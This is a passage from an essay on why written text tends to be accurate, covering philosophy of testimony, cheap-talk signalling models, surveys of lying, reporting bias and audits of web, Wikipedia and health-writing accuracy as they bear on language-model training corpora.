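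Reid also compared testimony with the senses. According to *Reid on Testimony and Perception* (1985), he held that people should trust both unless they have a reason not to, and that all human faculties sometimes lead to mistakes.

David Hume had given a different account in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He held that confidence in testimony comes only from observing "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". When experience is mixed, he thought, a reasonable person subtracts the smaller number of cases from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one leave a fairly strong one.

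Hume and Reid both thought that people usually tell the truth, but they disagreed about what entitles hearers to rely on what they are told. Reid's observation about children establishes less than he wanted, since a child could be born trusting even in a community whose reports were worthless. This trust would help the child only if adults were usually right about things that mattered to it, such as which berries were poisonous. On Hume's account, we have to discover whether testimony is reliable, and we could in principle find that it isn't.

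### Coady's objection to Hume

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that Hume's check of testimony against observation could not show testimony to be entirely unreliable. He first asked whose observations Hume meant. If Hume meant each person's own, hardly anyone has made enough of them. Most people have never watched blood circulate or checked the map of the world, and many have never seen a baby born. If he meant the observations of mankind, people know about nearly all of those through testimony, so using them to check testimony already assumes that testimony is reliable.

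People also forget the checks they did make. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, take an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird, who remembers the melting point of lead but not how he learned it. A person can know a great deal this way and still be unable to give the tally of successes and failures that Hume's method requires.

In his more ambitious argument, Coady imagines a visitor to Mars who wants to find out whether Martian reports match the facts. To count the matches, she must already know which Martian sounds are reports and what each one means. If the sounds bore no relation to the circumstances in which Martians made them, she could never learn this and would have no grounds for calling them reports. So the investigation Hume describes can begin only where many reports are already reliable.

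The argument shows that the reports must be connected with the facts, but the connection can be weak. Suppose the visitor knows that a Martian uses one sound for rain and another for dry weather, but not which is which. She notes the sound and the weather each day, then adopts whichever code makes the Martian right more often. If the Martian follows his own code nine days in ten, three days are enough to give her a 97% chance of choosing correctly. If he follows it only six days in ten, she needs about ninety days for the same chance. She would never make progress only if his sounds were independent of the weather.

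Coady's argument also leaves room for applying Hume's check to one subject at a time, and for reports on some subjects to fail it. Once the visitor has learned Martian from talk about rain and food, she can translate what Martians say about a distant city, travel there, and find that their reports are no better than guesses.

### Davidson on interpreting a stranger

Coady was developing an idea that Donald Davidson had made central to the philosophy of language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked how someone could learn to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of the language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. For example, she notices that Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it isn't.

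Whether Kurt accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes. He might accept "Es regnet" because it means that it is raining and he sees the rain, or because it means that the sun is shining and he is badly mistaken about the weather. The interpreter knows only which sentences Kurt accepts and when, and has to work out both his meanings and his beliefs from that. Davidson's solution is to assume that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings, and then to work out what his sentences mean. Davidson thought that we couldn't understand anyone without this assumption, which is called the principle of charity.

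People do something similar in their own language. In an example from Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), two people watch a ketch sail by, and one calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. If the speaker has a clear view, his companion may well conclude that he uses "yawl" to mean ketch, rather than that he has misperceived the boat.

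Lewis's convention ties assertion to belief, and Davidson's argument, if it works, ties belief to fact, so together they would connect what people say with how things are. But an interpreter who assumes that a speaker is right is assuming that the speaker agrees with her, and they could both be wrong. Davidson gave two answers in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983). First, he argued that an interpreter who knew everything would have to use the same method, and so would find most of the speaker's beliefs true. Second, he argued that in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. If rain is what makes Kurt accept "Es regnet", he can't usually be wrong about whether it's raining.

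The appeal to causes is more convincing than the appeal to an all-knowing interpreter, because that interpreter would find true beliefs only if the speaker could be interpreted at all. The appeal to causes works best for sentences whose causes are easy to observe. Rain can cause someone to accept a sentence about rain, but it is much harder to find a single regular cause for sentences about economic justice or the origin of the universe.

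Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that good interpreters don't always choose the reading that makes a speaker right. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The party's only martini drinker is a philosopher, but he is in another room, where Paul can't see him. Taking Paul to mean the man in the other room seems to be the charitable reading, since it makes his remark true. Grandy thought it more sensible to attribute to Paul the mistake that anyone in his position would make. Interpreters can therefore attribute false beliefs freely when they can explain how the speaker came to hold them.

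Charitable interpretation also guarantees only that a speaker is right as often as chance. If there are m states and m signals, an interpreter can list m codes such that each pairing of a state with a signal is correct under exactly one of them. The shares of signals that are correct under each code add up to 100%, so under the best code the speaker is right at least one time in m, which is the chance level. If the signals are independent of the states, no translation can make them informative.

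### Mistakes that whole communities shared

For many centuries, most educated Europeans believed that the sun went round the earth. Their physicians believed that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and bled patients to correct it. Although these beliefs were false, the people who held them understood one another well.

Davidson gave a partial answer in "Thought and Talk" (1975), where he doubted whether people with enough false beliefs about the earth would be thinking about the earth at all. People who believed that the sun circled the earth also had many true beliefs about the sun. They knew that it rises in the east and that days are longer in summer, and their astronomers could predict eclipses. Modern readers can tell that these people were wrong about the sun because they were right about so much else to do with it.

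This answer preserves Davidson's claim that most beliefs are true, but the claim then gives little reason to think that beliefs about disputed questions are true. There is no agreed way to count beliefs, and a person who is wrong about every large question in astronomy and medicine can still be right about thousands of small matters, such as where the door is.

The signalling game helps to explain both mistakes. One of Skyrms's variations has three states but only two signals and two acts. If two of the states call for the same act, the players do best to use one signal for both, and lose nothing by it. A farmer would sow on the same day whether the sun moved or the earth turned, so farmers had no practical need for words that separated the two correctly.

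Medicine is different, because whether to bleed a patient matters a great deal. In the game, the sender can observe the state, but no physician could see directly whether bleeding cured a fever. Recovery was also poor evidence that it did. If eight patients in ten recover with or without treatment, a physician who bleeds all ten will see eight recoveries and may credit the treatment. In the urn model, he would keep adding balls for bleeding. His notes could still be accurate about which patient had a fever, on what day he bled her and whether she lived.

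### From speech to writing

These arguments are about language in general, and most of their examples involve people talking face to face. Speech alone might keep words connected to the facts. The people of a town could speak as truthfully as anyone else but write by drawing sentences from a hat. Their writing would be meaningful, because speech had already given the words their meanings, but it would be random with respect to truth. Such a town is consistent with both Lewis's convention and Davidson's charity.

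But nobody in the town could find anything out by reading, so people would have little reason to read, just as Revere would have little reason to watch the tower if the sexton hung his lanterns without regard to the troops. People there would also struggle to share technical words. Most people who know the word "molybdenum" met it in print, and if printed sentences about molybdenum had no connection with the metal, readers could not learn from them what molybdenum is.

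Gomes and Shyam make a stronger claim about real text. They write that the texts developers train language models on "are not random" and are "tightly tethered to the world", because people have spent centuries recording what they learned by experiment and research. When they argue for what a model could learn from words alone, they also assume that the writers were reporting things they knew. Both the claim and the assumption are about what people have actually written, and we can't establish either from what people need in order to share a language.

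Those conditions require that, in any shared language, assertions about such things as rain, food and who is in the room depend on the facts at least often enough for a newcomer to learn the words. But the arguments don't establish how often people are right about contested questions. People could keep Lewis's convention equally well whether 95% or only 55% of what they wrote about diet was right.

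## What gives writers reasons to be accurate, and when do those reasons fail?

People can share a language and still be wrong about a great deal, so how accurate their writing is depends largely on why they write. A text carries information about a fact when that fact influences what the writer puts down. For example, a bus timetable depends on when the buses run, so if the bus company moved the 8.10 to 8.25, someone would change the timetable. A newspaper, however, may print a horoscope because an editor has space to fill. The editor would have printed the same words whatever was about to happen to the people it describes, so the horoscope carries no information about their week.

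A text can therefore have perfectly good causes without being accurate, or even informative.

### Which reasons depend on the facts

Writers who rely on their own records have the most obvious reason to make them accurate. A gardener who notes where the water pipe runs will use that note when digging next spring, and a shopkeeper who records more flour than he has may run out. This reason disappears when a mistake harms only other people. A builder who will never return to a house loses nothing if he draws the pipe in the wrong place.

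Writers may take care if readers can check their claims. Anyone who follows a recipe soon discovers if the baking time is wrong, but nobody can easily test a claim that a vitamin prevents dementia thirty years later. A writer who wants readers to come back also has a reputation to protect, though one who is anonymous or can start again under a new name has much less to lose. On a forum or in an online encyclopaedia, other people can correct a careless writer's mistakes, but an error can survive for years on a page that no expert reads.

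People also write for many reasons that have no direct connection with the facts, such as to sell things, win arguments, show which side they are on, amuse their friends or fill a page. Sperber, Clément and colleagues describe the resulting conflict in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). A listener normally wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener and would do best to say whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false.

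They add in a footnote that when a true statement and a false one would have equally good effects, the true one may be preferable because it is easier to manage. A liar has to invent details and remember them.

A writer can have different motives for different claims on the same page. A kettle advertisement usually gives the correct capacity, because a buyer can measure it and return the kettle, but its praise would be the same however bad the kettle was.

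### How much a biased adviser can reveal

Writers' and readers' interests usually conflict only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can pass between people in this position. Their model is the standard account of cheap talk: messages that take no effort or expense to send, carry no penalty if false, and that the reader can't check.

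Suppose a district officer knows how severe a drought is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The government doesn't know, and has to choose an amount of aid on the same scale. It wants the aid to match the severity, but the officer wants a little more for his district. If the severity is θ and the aid is a, their losses are

government: (θ − a)², officer: (θ + b − a)²,

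where b measures the officer's bias. Let b be 0.1.

The officer can't credibly report an exact figure. If the government believed exact figures, an officer who saw a severity of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the aid he wanted. If the government expected this and subtracted 0.1 from every report, he would report 0.6, and the government would have to subtract more.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the officer reports only whether the drought is "mild", meaning below some cut-off x, or "severe". The government's best response to "mild" is the middle of the lower range, x/2, and its best response to "severe" is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. For the code to hold, an officer who sees a severity of exactly x must have no preference between the two words. The aid he wants, x + b, must then lie halfway between the two amounts:

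x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the government gives 0.15 for a mild drought and 0.65 for a severe one. An officer who sees a severity of 0.25 wants 0.35. His only possible lie is to report a severe drought, which would get him 0.65. That is further from what he wants than 0.15 is, so he truthfully reports a mild drought.

The biased officer's one-word report reduces the government's uncertainty about the severity. The variance is 1/12, or 0.083, before the report and averages (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, after it, a reduction of 63%. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same average, 37/1200, for this case. The report carries 0.88 bits of information about which range the severity is in.

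Officers with a smaller bias b can use more categories. A code with N categories is possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and it leaves a variance of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The table gives the most informative code for several levels of bias.

| Bias b | Most categories the officer can use | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
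| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

At b = 0.25 the cut-off falls to zero, so no drought counts as mild and the government learns nothing. When b is between 0 and 0.25, the two sides' interests conflict less, and the government learns something about how severe the drought is. Sobel and Crawford proved more generally that a biased sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

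The officer's bias hurts him as well. Blume and colleagues note that the sender's average loss equals the reader's plus b². The officer would lose 0.01 on average if he could guarantee exact reports, but he loses 0.041 with the two-word code and 0.093 if the government learns nothing. A biased writer can therefore gain from an audit or a penalty for lying, because readers will then believe more of what he writes.

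At every level of bias, the model also has an equilibrium in which the officer writes anything and the government ignores him, like the uninformative equilibrium in Lewis's signalling game. The calculation therefore gives the most information that such talk can carry, and the actual amount may be lower.

### When lying is not free

Real writing is rarely pure cheap talk. Small changes to the model can let writers convey more information, so the 0.25 threshold shouldn't be taken as a general law.

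Surprisingly, the chance that a message will get lost can make a sender willing to communicate when a reliable message would reveal too much. In an example that Blume and colleagues take from the game theorist Roger Myerson, a sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and releases it in only one of two possible situations. The receiver knows which situation it is if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise can't tell whether it got lost or was never released, so a missing pigeon reveals less than it would if delivery were reliable.

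In the drought example, an error rate of 1 in 126 allows the officer to use three categories and reduces the remaining variance from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Noise makes the government respond less strongly to a report of low severity, which brings its response closer to what the officer wants. Blume and colleagues find that noise can also allow some communication when b is between 0.25 and 0.5.

The drawbacks of lying matter more in ordinary writing. Blume and colleagues describe work by Navin Kartik and two co-authors, who found that if lying has drawbacks for writers or some readers are credulous, writers can reveal the truth completely through inflated language, provided the scale has no upper limit. In employers' references, for example, if everyone writes "outstanding" for a good worker and "good" for a poor one, an experienced reader can correct for the exaggeration and work out the writer's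 real opinion. A newcomer who takes the references literally will hire the wrong people.

A few honest writers can also help keep reports informative. Ying Chen, whose work Blume and colleagues also summarise, added a small proportion of honest senders and naive receivers to the model. With one further assumption, only one equilibrium remained, and it approached the original model's most informative equilibrium as those proportions shrank towards zero. Readers who know that some reports are honest have a reason to keep reading, and biased writers must then consider how those readers will respond.

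Other writers can omit facts but can't safely invent them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure like this. Suppose hotels may omit their room size but face a large fine for misstating it. Hotels with the largest rooms will advertise the size. Guests who see no size will then assume that the rooms are smaller than average, which gives hotels with the next-largest rooms a reason to publish theirs. If this continues, only the hotel with the smallest rooms gains nothing by publishing. But this depends on guests noticing when an advertisement leaves out the size. If they don't, hotels can mislead them without stating anything false.

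### How often people lie

The models show what people with certain interests would do, but they don't establish how honest people are. Most of the evidence on honesty comes from asking people. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) had 77 college students and 70 local community members keep diaries of their lies. The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one. Both groups told more lies for their own benefit than for other people's, except in conversations between women, where the two kinds were equally common.

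*The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) tested whether these averages held for the wider population by asking 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers. The questions were part of an online survey that also covered household products. The researchers first defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead and explained that people sometimes lie for good reasons.

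People reported an average of 1.65 lies, close to the diary figures, but that average describes few of them. In the sample, 59.9% reported no lies, 5.3% told half of the 1,646 lies, and one person reported 53.

Lying looks this concentrated partly because the survey asked about a single day, and someone who lies twice a week will have no lies to report on most days. Over a week, 95% of participants in the two diary studies told at least one lie. Serota and colleagues reanalysed the student diaries and found that the seven most frequent liars, about 9% of the students who lied, told 26% of the lies. Two smaller diary studies gave similar shares. Lying was still uneven in the diaries, but much less so than in the one-day survey.

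In a later British survey, according to The Psychologist, only 24.4% said they told no lies on a typical day, and the average was just over two lies. People asked about a typical day may count habitual lies that they didn't happen to tell yesterday, so the two surveys don't prove that the British lie more. Serota (2021) calls the uneven distribution "exceptionally robust", but notes that earlier studies covered short periods. Those studies can't show whether people who lied a lot on one day are habitual liars or were having a difficult day.

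People might also lie about how often they lie. Serota and colleagues tried to reduce this by letting people answer in private and wording the question gently. In a follow-up paper, Serota and Levine (2014) cite a study in which people's reports of their own lies correlated with other measures of lying. The survey also found more lies than most of the diaries did, although on other sensitive subjects people usually admit to less in surveys than in diaries. This evidence makes gross under-reporting less likely, but can't rule it out.

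None of these studies measured what share of assertions are lies. If an average adult makes 200 assertions a day, 1.65 lies is less than 1% of them. The share must be much higher in situations that reward lying. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants tell actual lies in 28% to 75% of job interviews.

The figures are also an imperfect guide to a pretraining corpus. They mostly concern conversation, although one diary study of 28 students found less lying in e-mail than face to face, by instant message or on the telephone. An e-mail leaves a record that someone can produce later, which may explain part of the difference. The surveys also leave out honest mistakes, such as a sincere belief in a useless remedy.

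People who write more pages contribute more of the text in a corpus. Suppose 95 people in a town write one honest page each, and the other five write a hundred misleading pages each. The misleading writers make up 5% of the town but produce 84% of the pages. The surveys therefore give good reason to think that most people are usually honest, but weaker reason to think that most text on the web is honest.

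### Why readers trust, and whether trust keeps writers honest

Timothy Levine, who co-wrote the American survey, has built a theory of deception on such findings. Levine's (2014) *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* introduced the theory, which holds that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Levine regards the presumption as sensible, since most communication is honest most of the time and checking everything would make conversation very slow. It also makes people easier for the occasional liar to deceive.

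Sperber and colleagues doubt that trust can work this way, because people who looked for deception only when something seemed wrong would still need a way to notice that something was wrong. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which means monitoring what others tell them for signs of error or deceit. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people walk close to strangers without fear but constantly watch where others are going, usually without being aware of it.

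The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people automatically believe what they read. They showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In a later experiment, Uri Hasson and two co-authors used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

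If readers mainly check what matters to them, writers have less reason to be accurate about things that matter less. A false claim about the origin of a nursery rhyme might go uncorrected for longer than one about the price of a train ticket.

In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with another rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people judge honesty from whatever information is available. They find that the two theories propose very different mental processes but predict much the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart by observing what people do.

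Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant, which the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had questioned. This could be true of writers even if readers seldom check anything, because a small chance of exposure can be enough to deter a lie. Suppose a writer gains one unit from a lie that everyone believes, and loses 19 units if someone exposes it. The lie stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds 5%.

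Publishing a false claim can make exposure much more likely. If each reader has a 1% chance of checking a claim, independently of the others, a claim with ten readers has about a 10% chance of being checked at least once, and a claim with a thousand readers is almost certain to be checked. But the risk of exposure gives writers a reason to be accurate only if someone can find out the truth and being caught would harm the writer. A scientist who invents data may lose a career, while the owner of an anonymous advertising site may lose only a web address.

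### Passing on what one hasn't checked

People can also spread falsehoods without lying. Someone may forward a false news story because it is funny, or because it makes the other party look bad, without ever asking whether it is true. The surveys of lying would miss this, because someone who does this doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

Sperber and colleagues point out that checking information takes effort, and people are likely to do as little of it as they can when the information doesn't affect them. Someone who hears a radio comment about a sport he doesn't follow has no reason to wonder whether it is true. He may still repeat it to a friend who does follow the sport.

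What people share can be less informative than what they believe. Suppose a man reads 100 headlines, half of them true, and would judge 80% of each kind correctly if asked. If he shares whatever amuses him, and true and false headlines amuse him equally often, about half of what he shares will be false. If he shared only the headlines he believed, a fifth would be false.

### True sentences that misrepresent the world

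Suppose that 950 sheep on an island are white and 50 are black. Visitors mention the colour of a white sheep 1% of the time and the colour of a black one 50% of the time, and they never make a mistake. They will write about 9.5 sentences about white sheep and 25 about black ones. A reader can rely completely on any of these sentences for the colour of the sheep it describes. But a reader who counted the sentences would conclude that 72% of the island's sheep are black. A language model that had learned only to match the frequencies in the text would have the same bias.

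Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for this kind of mismatch between what happens and what people write down. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The text mentioned someone's head about a thousand times as often as someone's gallbladder, although almost everyone has both. The word "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". The text described people winning races six times as often as losing them.

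Their figures for crashes allow a comparison with real events. Dividing the number of mentions on the web by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 gives a rough measure of how much attention each kind received:

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
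| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column is only approximate because the mentions include crashes in other years and countries, but the differences are very large. A reader who judged danger by counting mentions would think aeroplanes were more dangerous than motorcycles, even though aeroplanes travelled about 650 times as far per crash.

Gordon and Van Durme trace much of the bias to cooperation between writers and readers. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people try to be as informative as necessary but no more. So they leave out what the reader already knows. Nobody describes "the man with two legs", and a writer who reports buying a book doesn't add that she then owned it. People also write about what interests or matters to them. A reporter covering a forest fire will count the houses that burned down, but probably not the chipmunks that died.

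The bias differs between kinds of writing, since a sports page and a business paper leave out different things. Some facts, such as that people can't walk through walls, are ones that writers of any kind rarely state. A corpus can therefore contain few of the facts that everyone knows, even if its writers are honest and well informed.

Some of what writers leave out can be inferred from what they write. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" would be an odd complaint if people didn't normally sleep every day, and "the tree had no branches" would hardly be worth writing if most trees had none. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for these clues instead of counting explicit statements. They warn that the clues are imperfect, because references to planes that crashed still greatly outnumber references to planes that landed.

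Reporting bias also affects people who depend on words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about the typical colours of animals reflected the inadequate information in what sighted people say. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) similarly found that, in large collections of text, writers were less likely to mention an object's colour if the object has one typical colour than if it comes in several.

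Language models have inherited some of these distortions. According to *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found in 2020 that pretrained models were better than earlier systems at judging events that are common but go unmentioned, yet overestimated the likelihood of very rare events. *Event knowledge in large language models* suggests that one reason models have trouble distinguishing unlikely events from likely ones may be that unlikely events are so common in text.

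Larger models have done better on at least one test, which asked for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models, such as GPT-2, exaggerated the bias in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that PaLM and GPT-3, then among the largest models, did significantly better than smaller ones and gave answers closer to people's judgments, although they too had learned only from text. This suggests that the text contained usable evidence about ordinary colours, even though counting the colour words next to each object would have been misleading.

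## How accurate is written text when someone checks it?

Reporting bias can mislead readers even when every sentence they read is true. To find out how many sentences are true, researchers must compare them with something they trust more, such as an airline's own records, a textbook or an expert's judgement. They have done this for some kinds of writing and hardly at all for others, and the results depend heavily on which claims they checked.

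### Share prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared the information that different websites gave about the same shares and flights. They chose these subjects because they expected fairly clean data, since a wrong price or departure time can do people real harm. In July 2011 they collected data on 1,000 shares from 55 sites every weekday, and in December 2011 on 1,200 flights from 38 sites every day.

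They took the correct answers for 100 flights from the airlines' own sites. For 200 shares, they used a vote among five well-known financial sites. They ignored small differences, such as ten minutes in a flight time.

| | Shares | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a site | 86% | 80% |
| Least and most accurate site | 6% and 97% | 43% and 99% |
| How often the most common answer was right | 90.8% | 86.4% |
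| The same, counting sites with shared data once | 92.3% | 92.7% |

The flight information was 80% accurate on average, while a time of day picked at random would fall within ten minutes of the right one only about once in 72 tries. The share site that was right 6% of the time in July was showing figures from an earlier day, because it had stopped updating its pages at the start of June.

Li and colleagues also examined a small sample of the conflicts by hand. They traced 46% of the conflicts about shares to differences in what a figure meant, such as whether a dividend covered a quarter or a year, and 34% to old data. Only 11% seemed to be plain mistakes. Of the conflicts about flights, 56% were plain mistakes and a third came from differences in meaning. For example, some sites counted a flight as departing when it left the gate and others when it took off.

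The standard for share prices is partly circular, because the five sites that voted on the correct answers were also among the 55 tested. One of the five, Bloomberg, still scored only 83%, perhaps because it calculated some statistics differently. The flight results don't have this problem, because Li and colleagues left the airlines' sites out of the scores.

### Facts from millions of websites

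In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried to measure accuracy across the whole web. They used software to extract 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They looked up each statement in Freebase, a large database of facts, and counted it as true if Freebase gave the same value and false if Freebase gave only other values. They left out statements for which Freebase had no value.

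They could judge 26% of the statements this way, and only 20% of those were true. But the software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the 20% figure doesn't show how much of the web is true. For example, one rule assumed that "the president of" was always followed by the person's country, so it made an error whenever someone was the president of a company.

Dong and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that estimates the software's errors and the websites' errors separately. It scored 5.6 million websites and estimated that 52% of them were more than 80% accurate. However, the model starts by default by assuming that every site is 80% accurate, and scores near 80% were the most common, so the 52% figure may partly reflect that assumption.

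A manual check gives firmer evidence about the highest-scoring sites. Dong and colleagues randomly picked 100 sites with scores above 90% and examined ten statements from each. They judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their statements were trivial, off the site's main topic or badly extracted, and none failed for inaccuracy.

All 15 sites on a list of gossip websites scored in the bottom half for accuracy, though 14 of them were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a site. Forums often scored badly too. For example, one user of Yahoo's question site wrote that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, is from New Zealand.

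Both studies covered only facts that fit into a table. These facts usually have one agreed answer, which a site can copy from a database, and mistakes in them are easy to spot. A page might give a politician's date of birth correctly, misrepresent everything he did in office, and still count as fully accurate. Ordinary prose therefore probably contains more errors than these accuracy rates suggest.

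### Wikipedia

Encyclopaedia articles are closer to ordinary prose, and Wikipedia matters especially because developers often include it in training text. For the best-known audit, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Jim Giles, 2005), the journal Nature sent experts pairs of entries on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which.

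The 42 usable reviews listed 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per entry respectively. Reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. Many of the others were small, such as calling the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th. The entries on Mendeleev had the most mistakes.

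Encyclopaedia Britannica disputed the study in a 2006 reply, noting that news organisations around the world had reported that Wikipedia was almost as accurate as Britannica. The journal had counted 32% more faults in Wikipedia. Neither encyclopaedia's total gives an error rate, though, because the reviewers didn't count the correct statements. An entry with four mistakes would have an error rate of 2% if it contained 200 statements, but 20% if it contained 20.

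*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with standard textbooks and found that the information was 99.7% accurate, with similar results for the English version. The articles contained 83.8% of the textbook information overall. They contained 91.3% of the information on what the drugs are for, but only 68.0% of the information on how the body absorbs and eliminates them.

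*Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* (2011) describes an earlier study that found the same pattern. Wikipedia had answers to only 40% of a set of questions about drugs, compared with 82.5% for a professional reference work, but it contained few factual errors. Some gaps were deliberate. Wikipedia's style manual discourages editors from giving doses, partly because an altered dose could badly hurt someone.

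A more recent audit, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), looked for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. The researchers drew 700 statements at random from the English version of November 2024, then used software built on a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for statements that contradicted them. The software flagged 44 of the 700, and people confirmed 23 of those, which is 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers put the true rate between 1.6% and 5.0%, and probably higher if the software missed some contradictions.

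In one example from a related dataset, an article correctly states that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

A contradiction rate can be higher or lower than the error rate. If one article gives the right date and another the wrong one, both statements count as contradictory, although one of them is true. But a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts isn't counted.

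Semnani and colleagues also report that contradictions were much more common in history (17.7%) than in mathematics (5.6%). Both rates are above the overall 3.3%, and 23 confirmed cases are too few for precise figures by subject, so these rates are safer to use as a rough ranking.

Many of the errors were near misses. In a separate collection of 331 contradictory statements, 54.7% of the contradictions were between numbers, and in 42% of those, the numbers differed by just one, often in a date. Suppose a reader knows only that a battle took place within a certain 500-year period, and an article dates it one year too late. If the reader knows that such dates are seldom off by more than a year, they can still use the article to narrow the 500 possible years to three.

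### Writing about health

Health writing outside encyclopaedias varies much more in accuracy. *Contrasting academic and lay press print coverage* (2017) examined articles about the Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016. Academic articles contained more errors on average than those in newspapers, magazines or blogs, though not more than those on alternative websites. One academic paper had 30 erroneous statements.

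Newspapers weren't necessarily the better source. The academic articles were typically over eight pages long, while those in the popular press were often under two. The academic articles also covered 45.1% of the topics on the researchers' list, while newspaper articles covered only 7.1%. Longer articles have more room for errors, so ranking publications by errors per article can give a different order than ranking them by errors per statement.

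Health advice on social media has a worse reputation. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2021) reviewed 69 studies and found that false claims were most common on Twitter and in posts about smoking products and drugs, and were also common in posts about vaccines. Researchers tend to study these subjects, rather than routine ones such as how to treat a blister, because they already know that false claims circulate about them. Rates from these studies therefore shouldn't be applied to health advice in general.

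### Fabricated news and the claims that fact-checkers choose

Fabricated news stories get a lot of attention. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) reports an estimate that the average American adult read and remembered at least one around the 2016 election. The researchers who made the estimate also collected 156 such stories, which people had shared 38 million times.

Whether 38 million is a lot depends on how much else people read and watched. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined records of what Americans viewed on television, computers and phones. It found that news of every kind made up at most 14.2% of their daily media consumption, and fabricated news made up 0.15%, or roughly 1% of the news they consumed. The researchers classified whole publishers rather than single stories, so these figures leave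 out false stories from ordinary news organisations.

The figure also measures what people read, which can be quite different from what a training corpus contains. A fabricated story that nobody opened may have the same weight in the corpus as an equally long report that a million people read.

Claims in collections of fact-checks are far less accurate. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses 251,326 claims in 51 languages, more than 75% of which professional fact-checkers had rated as false or misleading. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) counts 90% of a collection of 60,000 claims as false, but this includes partly true and unproven claims.

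Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. They have little time and spend it on claims that look both doubtful and harmful, and nobody needs them to confirm that Paris is in France. The effect of this choice is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of false claims for each true one:

odds among checked claims = odds among all claims × k,

where k is how many times more likely fact-checkers are to choose a false claim than a true one. If 75% of the checked claims are false, the odds are 3 to 1. With k = 10, about 23% of all claims would be false, and with k = 150, only about 2% would be. Since nobody knows k, the 75% says almost nothing about how much of the web is false.

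### What goes into a training corpus

Developers also select and filter training text, so it isn't a random sample of the web. Each step could make the text more or less accurate than the web as a whole.

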